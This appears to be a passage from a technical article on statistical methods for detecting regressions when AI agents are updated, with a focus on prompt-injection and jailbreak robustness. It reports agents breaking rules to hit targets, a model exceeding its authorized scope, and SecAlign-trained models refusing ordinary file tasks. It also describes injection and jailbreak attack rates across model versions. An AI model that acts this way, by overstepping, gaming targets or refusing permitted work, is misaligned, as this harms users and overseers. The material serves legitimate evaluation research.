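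Miller's 2024 guide to statistics for language model tests drew attention to the problem and, according to Chandrahas, found that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. Large clusters matter even when the correlation within them is tiny. Kotawala found that on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, the correlation within subjects was close to zero for most pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard, but 0.036 for one pair. With about 859 questions per subject, this raised the number of questions needed to compare that pair from 432 to 13,621, more than the whole benchmark has.

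The simplest remedy is to bootstrap whole clusters, which doesn't require estimating *r*. The developer draws 40 user requests at random, with repeats allowed, and includes all the attacks and runs that belong to each one.

This is harder with AgentDojo, because two cases can share an attacker goal as well as a request. The developer could draw both requests and goals at random, but the workspace application has only six goals, which is too few to estimate how results would vary with new ones. It is more honest to report the result for each goal separately, and the developer will probably learn more from writing new goals than from writing new requests.

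Comparisons that share a version are also not independent. A developer who compares ten releases with each other has 45 comparisons, and one unusually bad release affects nine of them. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) measures the effect of this sharing on 134 entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The entries form 8,911 pairs, of which 15.9% have scores within 5 points of each other. The interval around that percentage was 2.4 to 2.9 times as wide when Huang treated the entries as a random sample of possible agents and accounted for shared entries as when the pairs were treated as independent. In a mathematical model with a known true value, nominal 95% intervals for 160 entries contained that value only 16% of the time when they ignored the sharing.

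The correction is necessary only for claims about future releases. A developer who says that attack resistance fell in 12 of the 45 comparisons is describing the recorded scores of the ten releases, so the count is exact and doesn't have to be corrected for which releases were sampled.

### Testing many slices

Scoring each slice separately can reveal losses that the total doesn't show, but testing more slices also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

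Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With 20 slices, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 20, the second with 0.05 / 19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged slices on average, which suits a developer who plans to investigate every flagged slice anyway.

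Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, an exam benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant once the correction covered all 36 pairs. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant, but it requires results for individual questions, which were not public.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but also makes real regressions harder to detect. With 20 slices, the first threshold is 0.0025. Under the exact McNemar test, a slice can reach that threshold only if at least ten tasks change outcome, and if exactly ten change, all of them must change for the worse. A slice with nine tasks could therefore fall from a perfect score to zero without being flagged.

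The worst of 20 slices will usually look bad by chance, so it's better to name a few important slices before the test and give each enough tasks. The developer can still look through the others, but should check any apparent loss with fresh runs before treating it as real.

### Show that the loss is small enough

Suppose the developer has time for only 50 tasks, and the new version loses six and gains two. The exact p-value is 0.29, so the result is not significant, but this doesn't show that the update is safe. The estimated loss is 8 points, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 19. The test was too small to detect even a large loss. A developer who accepts every update that shows no significant loss could therefore get almost any update accepted by testing on fewer tasks.

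In a non-inferiority test, the developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss they will tolerate. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least that much, and the update passes only if the data make this implausible. To check this, the developer calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit for the loss, which is the estimated loss plus 1.645 standard errors, and sees whether it is below the margin.

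In the example from the first section, the new version lost 20 tasks and gained 22, so it scored 1 point higher, but the upper limit for its loss is about 4.3 points. The update therefore passes with a 5-point margin but fails with a 2-point one. For the new model that lost 24 tasks and gained 10, the upper limit is 11.7 points, so it fails with any reasonable margin.

Tight margins need many tasks. Suppose the versions are equally good on average but disagree on 15% of tasks, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing such an update. Kotawala's formula still applies, with 1.645 in place of 1.96 for a one-sided test and the margin in place of the difference:

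*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / margin²

| Margin | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 9,300 |
| 2 points | about 2,300 |
| 5 points | about 370 |
| 10 points | about 93 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. AgentDojo's original 629 cases would support a margin of about 3.8 points if they were independent, but they share requests and goals, so the margin they actually support is larger. The developer also needs more tasks if the update is slightly worse than the old version. If the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, the gap between them is only 1 point, and the developer needs about 9,300 tasks for the update to have the same chance of passing.

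Repeated runs can reduce the number of tasks needed. If run noise accounts for 0.12 of the 0.15 variance, running each version five times per task cuts the variance to 0.03 + 0.024 = 0.054, and a 2-point margin then needs about 830 tasks instead of 2,300. Total runs per version rise from 2,300 to about 4,200, so this makes sense only if writing tasks is expensive.

The right margin depends on how much harm the lost tasks would do, so no formula can choose it. Users of the inbox assistant might accept a 5-point loss on tasks where the attack spoils the summary, but not on tasks where it sends their mail to a stranger. The developer can set a different margin for each slice and require the update to pass all of them. The false alarm problem from the previous section doesn't arise here, because a bad update would have to pass by luck on the slice where its loss exceeds the margin. However, a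 good update has more chances to fail by bad luck, so each slice needs more tasks. The developer must also set the margins before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to choose margins the update meets.

### When nothing goes wrong

For the most harmful attacks, developers hope to see no failures. If neither version fails, McNemar's test is useless because there are no discordant tasks, but developers can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

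*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive. In one scenario, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible, and it has permission to edit patient records. These are not adversarial tasks, because there is no attacker, but the arithmetic for comparing two versions of an agent is the same. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs.

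If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

For 80 independent runs, the bound is 4.5%. Li and colleagues report 8.8% because they count only the 40 scenarios as independent. The two versions of a scenario have the same files, tools and temptation, so an agent that behaves well in one will probably behave well in the other.

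Claude never failed, so we can't use its results to measure how strongly the outcomes of a scenario's two versions are linked, but we can use Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When ordered to reach the target, Gemini broke a rule in 17 of the 40 scenarios. It also broke a rule in the other version of 14 of those 17 scenarios, and of 4 of the remaining 23. A second run of the same scenario therefore adds some information, but much less than a new scenario would. The true upper bound on Claude's failure rate probably lies between 4.5% and 8.8%, and 8.8% is the safer figure to report.

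The same issue affects security results. *CapLite* reports no successful attacks in 13,935 episodes, or 929 for each of its 15 models. If every episode were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.03%. If all the models faced the same 929 cases, counting by case would raise the bound to about 0.4%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, and real attackers may try others.

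To show that a failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 370 independent tasks with no failures, or about 300 for a one-sided bound. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes roughly ten times as many. Few collections of attacks are that large, so finding no failures on a severe attack usually supports a weaker claim than it seems to.

### Stop early when the answer is clear

All the tests so far need the number of tasks to be fixed in advance, but the answer is sometimes clear much sooner. A developer who checks the p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will get too many false alarms, because each check is another chance to get a low p-value by luck. Kotawala describes a stricter threshold that remains valid however often anyone checks. On MMLU-Pro, it required 2.15 times as many questions to detect a difference.

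A sequential test avoids much of that cost by fixing the stopping rule in advance. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an open-source tool that uses one to find regressions in agents. The tool runs an agent many times on the same scenario and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. To test a single version, the developer sets a required pass rate, such as 85%. The agent passes if the whole 95% interval for its pass rate is at or above this threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the verdict for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs. After 200, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

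The sequential version compares two possibilities, for example that the agent still passes 90% of the time or that it has fallen to 80%. After each run, the tool updates a running score:

after a pass, add log(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

after a failure, add log(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.693

One failure raises the score about as much as six passes lower it, because a failure is twice as likely if the agent has regressed, while a pass is only slightly less likely. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop, the agent passes the test when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to +2.89. An agent that never fails a run passes the test after 20 runs. Bhardwaj puts the average at about 52 runs for an agent that still passes 90% of runs, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 100. An agent whose pass rate is halfway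 between the regressed and unregressed rates takes longest, about 80 runs on average.

When the runs cover different attacked tasks, the developer should run the tasks in random order. Otherwise the test might stop before it reaches the attacks that matter most.

Bhardwaj tried the tool on five models and three kinds of agent (shopping, customer support and coding), using 7,605 runs that cost $227. In the experiment on cost, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average instead of a fixed 100. However, the agents passed every run, so the test always reached the pass boundary about as fast as it could. It would need more runs for an agent that sometimes fails, as nearly all agents do under attack.

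AgentAssay has a separate rule for comparing two versions. It returns fail if the loss is significant and at least as large as a threshold the developer sets. It returns pass if the loss is not significant and the test was large enough to detect a loss of that size. This is much better than accepting any non-significant result, but it's not quite a non-inferiority test, because a loss just short of significance can pass even though the confidence interval extends beyond the threshold.

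The rule can also give an inconclusive verdict that more runs won't change. Suppose the threshold is 10 points and thousands of runs show a statistically significant loss of 4. The update can't pass because the loss is significant, and it can't fail because the loss is below the threshold. A non-inferiority test would pass this update with a 10-point margin and reject it with a 2-point margin.

The comparison is unpaired, which makes sense for repeated runs of one scenario because there is no reason to match the old version's first run with the new version's first run. On a set of 200 different tasks, an unpaired comparison would lose the benefit of pairing the two versions' results on each task.

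### Changed behavior and lost performance

A pass or fail result leaves out most of what happened in a run. AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a fingerprint of 14 numbers that describe things like how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. Hotelling's T² test then checks whether the average fingerprint differs between versions. It extends the ordinary test of two averages to all 14 numbers at once and accounts for the correlations between them.

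In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method detected changes 86% of the time (about 79% in some places in the paper's text), while tests based on passes and failures detected none. But every agent passed every run, so there was no loss of performance to find, and the pass-or-fail tests correctly found none. The results therefore don't show that fingerprints are better at finding regressions. Bhardwaj describes experiments with deliberate regressions as still in preparation and did not test agents under attack.

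On attacked tasks, a change in behavior could mean an improvement or a loss. If a new version of the inbox assistant becomes safer by stopping to ask the user about a suspicious message, it will take more steps and write longer answers, so its fingerprint will change. But a version that sends the summary to an attacker instead of the user makes the same number of tool calls and writes an answer of the same length, so its fingerprint may hardly change.

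Fingerprints are most useful when the developer hasn't deliberately changed the agent, for example when a provider may have silently updated the model. A shift is then a reason to run the full paired test. After a deliberate update, a shift is expected, so the developer needs the checks on the user's task and the attacker's goal to tell whether the agent has got worse.

AgentAssay can also analyze stored records of earlier runs, which Bhardwaj reports cuts the cost of testing by 100%. Developers can use these records to study a version that has already run, for example to see which tools it uses. But Bhardwaj acknowledges that they have to run a new version to find out whether it has regressed.

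## Know what model updates have done to agents under attack

Published comparisons of successive model versions show both gains and losses, but only some of them tested agents, where the model works through a task with tools and can take harmful actions. In a single-prompt test, the tester sends one message and reads the answer. Most of these tests measure jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas a prompt injection comes from a stranger and works against the user. An update could strengthen a model against one and weaken it against the other, so jailbreak results are weak evidence about the inbox assistant.

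### Developers' own results

Anthropic compares new Claude models with earlier versions in the models' system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5. Attackers who planted injections succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%. In the same test, the success rate within 15 attempts barely changed between two OpenAI models, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol, so a developer who moves from GPT-5.5 to one of them may end up with a more vulnerable agent.

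Versions need to face the same number of attempts, because success rates climb quickly as attackers retry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that the model is more vulnerable in some situations than in others, so a developer may learn more by repeating attacks in the weak situations than by testing every situation once more.

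Figures from different model cards do not form one continuous history, because the tests change. TechFeed reports that the test in the Opus 5 card, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly stopped failing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while attacks on Opus 4.8 coding agents succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The difference may not be a regression, because Opus 4.8 faced an attacker that adapted to it, and the attacks on Opus 4.6 may have been easier. Only running both models against the same attacks could show whether Opus 4.8 is worse.

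The biggest reported improvement is in web browsing. Anthropic hired professional attackers to test Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments held out from training, and VentureBeat reports that they hijacked it about 31% of the time before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.8%, so chance can't explain the drop. Easier attacks could explain it, and if the Opus 5 figure includes safeguards, changes to the model itself may account for only part of it.

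All these figures are attack success rates, so they don't measure whether the new model completes fewer of its users' tasks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a similar trade-off, but for harmful user requests instead of injections. In security-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that are difficult or impossible to complete within the agent's permissions. OpenAI designed the test in response to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test has no attacker, and OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

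### Nine model families under pressure

Li and colleagues also ran old and new versions from nine model families on ODCV-Bench, where the pressure to break a rule comes from a performance target rather than an attacker. A panel of language models judged whether each version had deliberately broken a rule.

| Family | Old version | New version | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
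| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
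| Qwen 3-Max → 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five. Only the increases for Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero. Even if no family had really changed, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one of the nine intervals would exclude zero. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, Grok's increase easily remains significant after Holm's correction, but GPT's only barely does.

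Both increases also depend on how the runs were scored. The panel of four judges included GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, and Li and colleagues discarded each model's verdicts on its own runs because both models judged their own runs leniently. Including those verdicts would lower the new rates to 17.5% and 59.0%, and the increases to about 11 and 19 points. No human checked the judges' verdicts, although at least three of the four judges agreed on 96.5% of all runs.

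Counting violations can miss an improvement too. The judges also rated severity from 0 to 5, and GLM's average fell clearly, from 1.96 to 0.92, even though its violation rate may not have changed. Severity also fell clearly for MiniMax and Gemini.

Developers sometimes change a model's size instead of its generation. When Li and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss at 20 and 120 billion parameters, the larger one broke a rule in 10 of 80 cases where the smaller had complied, and complied in 4 where the smaller had broken one. The larger model was more likely to read the source code of its tools and find loopholes there. The two models' results differed in only 14 cases, so the difference could be chance (p = 0.18). When a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was compared with the much larger Max version, the larger model broke a rule in 1 case where the smaller had complied, and complied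 in 13 where the smaller had broken one.

### When security training breaks the agent

An update meant to make an agent safer can stop it from working at all. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small open models trained against prompt injection with three methods. StruQ trains a model on inputs that separate instructions from data, SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign.

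The agents attempted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with a limit of ten steps per task. Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results but planted no working attacks.

| Model | Training | Valid first step | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 14.4% |
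| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 99.0% |

The attack-like phrases can't have caused the failures on the first step, because at that point the agent has read only its instructions and the user's request. StruQ models mostly wrote tool calls that the harness couldn't parse, while SecAlign models refused. In one example, the user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder. The original Llama model listed the files and finished in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it couldn't interact with files, although its instructions described the tool for doing so.

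A chatbot user can rephrase a request after a refusal, but an agent's harness usually treats the refusal as a temporary error and prompts the model again. The model has the same training and nearly the same input, so it refuses again. Each refusal uses up a step, and after the tenth the task times out. Stopping after two identical refusals would save money but wouldn't recover the task.

Agents sometimes recover from a failed first step by retrying. The StruQ version of Llama failed on the first step far more often than the SecAlign version, yet it timed out less often. Checking the first step is a quick way to spot a broken update, but it can't replace a full run.

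The abstract compares timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for undefended models, but those figures come from different base models. Mistral timed out on 49.5% of tasks before any security training, and SecAlign doubled that rate. StruQ added about six timeouts in 97 tasks on Llama, which would be statistically significant only if no task had improved. The paper's completion rates may hide further losses. Completed and timed-out tasks always add up to 100%, so a run that finished early with a wrong answer seems to count as completed.

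Meta SecAlign did almost no damage to tool use, so security training doesn't have to break it. This comparison is less exact than the others because Li and Zhao compared Meta SecAlign's timeout rate with that of Llama-3-8B instead of its own base model, Llama-3.1-8B. All the models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be damaged less.

Li and Zhao also sent the models 350 single prompts, including 61 harmless ones such as technical documents that contain security terms. The original Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless prompts. With SecAlign, it refused 26.7% of the attacks and 24.6% of the harmless prompts. They designed the set to expose reversals like this, so the rates would probably be less extreme in ordinary use. The attacks were mostly jailbreaks, which SecAlign isn't meant to stop. Still, a developer who installs such a model to protect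 an agent against injections could make the agent easier to jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks across four generations

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search starts from 400 harmful requests, tries different ways of disguising them and keeps the best attack of each type. The attack success rate is the share of the kept attacks that get a response a small language model judges harmful and not a refusal.

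| Model | Attack success rate | Standard deviation over three searches | Success rate of the 400 plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 3.7 points | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | 10.6 points | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 1.3 points | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 4.2 points | 4.6% |

Mitra ran the search three times per model, each time with a different random seed. All three results for Gemma 3 (32.9% to 35.2%) are higher than all three for Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%), but three searches per model are too few for a permutation test to reach the usual 5% threshold. The test's p-value is the share of possible divisions of the six results into two groups of three that separate them at least as strongly as the real one. Two of the 20 possible divisions separate the results completely, since either group could hold the high ones, so the smallest possible p-value is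 0.10. With four searches per model, there would be 70 divisions and the smallest p-value would be 0.029. Mitra suggests at least five searches. The first version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra has withdrawn because a rounding problem in the code produced them.

The results on plain requests are separate evidence that Gemma 3 was weaker. The gap between 5.2% and 11.3% on 400 requests is about three standard errors if the requests are independent. But both measures rely on the judge model, and a larger judge confirmed only 34 of 46 responses that the first had called harmful. The cause of the difference is also unknown, because Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, but size and training changed too.

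Replaying old attacks can make an update look safer than it is. When Mitra replayed attacks found against other generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5% to 6.7% succeeded. A developer who had collected attacks against Gemma 2, where 19.0% worked, would have seen a large improvement after the update, but a new search found that Gemma 3 was more vulnerable. The 400 plain requests did reveal the regression, because nobody had selected them for success against Gemma 2. A frozen test set should therefore include attacks that were not chosen for their success against the old version.

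The average also obscures large changes on individual topics. Gemma 4 has the lowest overall attack success rate, but misinformation attacks succeeded against it 52.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for Gemma 2. Gemma 4's misinformation rate varied widely across the three searches against it. The success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 47.2% for Gemma 2 to 1.9% for Gemma 4.

Newer commercial models show a similar rise and fall in resistance to jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that resistance improved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell below the Opus 4.8 level with Fable 5.1, although Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a different attacker model.

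### The same recipe can produce different weaknesses

More searches would show how reliably Mitra's method finds attacks on Gemma 3, but not whether Google would get an equally vulnerable model if it trained Gemma 3 again. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They ran pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, three times on each of 25 data recipes. They then made two versions of each pretrained model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order.

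Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation across prompts between the two models' non-refusal rates, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

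Two models from one pretraining run fail on nearly the same prompts. A second run on the same data produces noticeably different weaknesses, and using new data adds only a little more difference. Reusing the original random seed barely made the weaknesses more alike (correlation 0.844), because tiny differences in how the hardware performs the calculations build up during training.

Chang and colleagues then replaced the safety data for one recipe with other public data. The gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that didn't was 0.178, close to the 0.175 with the original safety data, so the differences between runs aren't specific to one set of safety data. But both figures compare models that had the same safety data, so they don't measure how much changing that data affects which jailbreaks work.

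If the provider has changed only the later stages of training, the old model's weaknesses are a good guide to the new model's. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. After a new pretraining run, the developer therefore needs to search for attacks again, even if the provider describes the update as minor.

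It also limits what anyone can conclude from one model per generation. The data recipe affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on, but a single model's average still estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.4 points. A difference of less than about 10 points between two single models could therefore come from the training runs alone. That figure may not hold for larger models or for prompt injections, which the study didn't test. The judge also missed many refusals, but the authors' own labels for four models confirmed that models from the same run were more alike.

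### Predicting which tasks will break

If a developer could predict negative flips, they could test only the tasks at risk or send those tasks to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for predictors in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a sixth between two very unequal versions. They tried signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the change in an answer's probability between versions. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random question that hadn't flipped, so guessing would score 0.5.

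On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly, but only between 0.59 and 0.63 across all questions. Low confidence probably identifies questions that the new model gets wrong, and the old model got many of those wrong too. Restricting the questions this way also makes the prediction less useful, because it requires an answer key, and a developer who has one can run the new model and count the flips.

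Other signals worked better on harder maths and on code, but none was best for every update. One measures how much more probability the new model assigns to its own answer than the old model does. On HumanEval, it scored 0.80 for one Qwen update and 0.54 for a Mistral one. These code results come from only 10 to 17 flips per update. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This recovered some lost answers but gave up some that only the new model got right. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (three of HumanEval's 164 problems). They chose the risk signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

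None of the six benchmarks contains attacks or uses agents. An agent that mistakes a planted instruction for its user's may follow it confidently, so a check for low confidence could miss the attack. Sending risky inputs to the old model would also let attackers write text that triggers the switch and then exploit weaknesses the update had fixed.

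## Keep an update from making the agent worse

No known signal reliably predicts which tasks an update will break, so developers have to prevent regressions or catch them before release. Developers who train the model themselves can penalize it for losing abilities the old version had, and even those who use someone else's model can reject an update that breaks too many tasks.

### Train the new model to keep old successes

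Between 2021 and 2024, researchers published several training methods that pull a new model toward the old one. One is distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output probabilities. Engineers usually use it to copy a large model into a small one, but Xie and colleagues used the old version as the teacher. They wanted to minimize the new model's errors subject to a limit on its negative flips. A training algorithm can't follow that limit directly, because a flip either happens or doesn't, so small changes to the model usually leave the count unchanged. They replaced the limit with a penalty:

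loss = task error + penalty weight × KL(old probabilities, new probabilities)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The penalty applied only to training examples on which the new model was making a negative flip at that point in training.

On seven text-classification tasks, distillation cut the average negative flip rate from 4.57% to 2.91% when the large version of BERT replaced the small one, and from 4.31% to 2.99% when the new model was the same size as the old. In the same-size case, letting five new models vote cut the rate to 1.90% without using the old model, so many of those flips probably came from random variation in training. Voting helped less when the new model was larger (3.63%), and it requires running five models instead of one.

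A cheaper method is to average the two models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied text classifiers retrained after new data arrived. They started the new model from the old one's weights, trained it on all the data and then mixed the two:

mixed weights = *a* × old weights + (1 − *a*) × new weights

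The mixed model is identical to the new model at *a* = 0 and to the old one at *a* = 1. Across three datasets, mixing cut negative flips by up to a factor of three without losing the accuracy gained from the new data. In all but one experiment, some value of *a* above zero matched the accuracy of ordinary retraining with significantly fewer flips. Trying another value requires no more training, but the developer should choose the value using tasks that aren't in the final test. The method needs two models with the same architecture and closely related weights, so it doesn't work when an unrelated model replaces the old one.

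Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, considered what happens when the underlying language model is replaced. Developers often specialize such a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task, and each new model needs a new adapter. MUSCLE trains that adapter a second time. For each token, or piece of text, in the training data, it checks whether the model currently predicts the right one:

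if right, match the probabilities of the new model with its ordinary adapter

if wrong, match the probabilities of the old model

When Llama 1 was replaced by Llama 2, MUSCLE cut negative flips on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions, which is the 40% reduction the paper highlights. But MUSCLE also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors that could be negative flips. The relative rate from the first section, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. Gains were small when the new model was already much better than the old one. Between two early Phi models, MUSCLE barely changed the number of flips on maths problems and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

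The training most relevant to security teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, and it can make the model refuse too much. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, give the example of a model that, after such training, would no longer directly answer a harmless question about the toughest questions in the world. Their method adds a penalty to the usual preference training:

loss = preference loss + penalty weight × KL(old probabilities, new probabilities)

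The penalty applies only when the new model seems to have got worse. In direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, that is when the new model gives the preferred answer a clearly lower probability than the old model did. When training uses a separate reward model to grade answers, it is when the old model's answer gets a clearly higher grade than the new model's.

Zhu and colleagues tested both forms on a model with 7 billion parameters and four sets of preference data. They counted a negative flip whenever a judge preferred the old model's answer. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, FlipGuard had a lower rate of negative flips in all eight comparisons than either ordinary training or distillation applied to every example. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the rate by 2.4 to 25.6 percentage points. The largest reduction, from 53.6% to 28.0%, was on a Chinese dataset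 about safety and responsibility.

None of these four studies tested an agent or a task with an attack. A penalty like FlipGuard's might have limited the damage that security training did to tool use in the Autonomy Tax experiments, but nobody has tried it there. Copying the old model is also riskier when tasks contain attacks. MUSCLE trains the new model to match the old one whenever the new one is wrong, even if the old one was wrong too, on the assumption that users prefer familiar mistakes. If both versions of the inbox assistant obeyed a planted note, this rule would train the new one to keep obeying it. Developers who adapt these methods should therefore train the new agent to imitate the old one only on tasks the old one passed in the strict sense.

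### Accept an edit only when its gains are reliable

Training methods require access to the model's weights, which most developers who build on commercial models don't have. They can edit the harness instead, and some agents now edit their own. A language model proposes a change to the agent's written instructions, and an acceptance gate keeps or rejects it based on test results. The usual gate keeps any edit that raises the total score, so it would accept the update in the first section that gained 22 tasks and lost 20.

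Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a stricter gate. It runs the current and edited instructions on the same validation tasks and counts the wins *w*, which only the edited version passes, and the losses *l*, which only the current version passes. An edit must meet three conditions:

1. The weighted gain, *w* − λ*l*, is above zero.
2. The wins are too numerous to be plausible luck.
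3. The losses are at most a set share of the tasks the current version passes.

The number λ, which is at least 1, sets how many wins it takes to make up for one loss. With λ = 2, an edit breaks even when two thirds of the tasks that change outcome are wins. In general the break-even share is λ / (1 + λ), and the second condition tests whether the true share is higher. If *X* is the number of wins in *w* + *l* independent draws, each with that break-even chance of being a win, then

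p-value = P(*X* ≥ *w*)

The gate accepts the edit only if this probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%. With λ = 1, the calculation is a one-sided McNemar's test. With larger values of λ, the edit needs much stronger evidence to pass.

| Losses | Wins needed when λ = 1 | Wins needed when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |

For example, five wins and no losses have a p-value of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, when λ is 1. When λ is 2, seven wins and no losses have a p-value of (2/3)⁷, or 5.9%, so an eighth win is needed, which lowers it to 3.9%.

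Anyone who implements SAGE should check this formula, because the paper prints it as P(*X* > *w*), which excludes the probability of getting exactly the observed number of wins. Under that version, one win and no losses would have a p-value of zero and pass at any significance level. The paper also says the p-value is 1 when no task changes outcome, which is true only with "≥".

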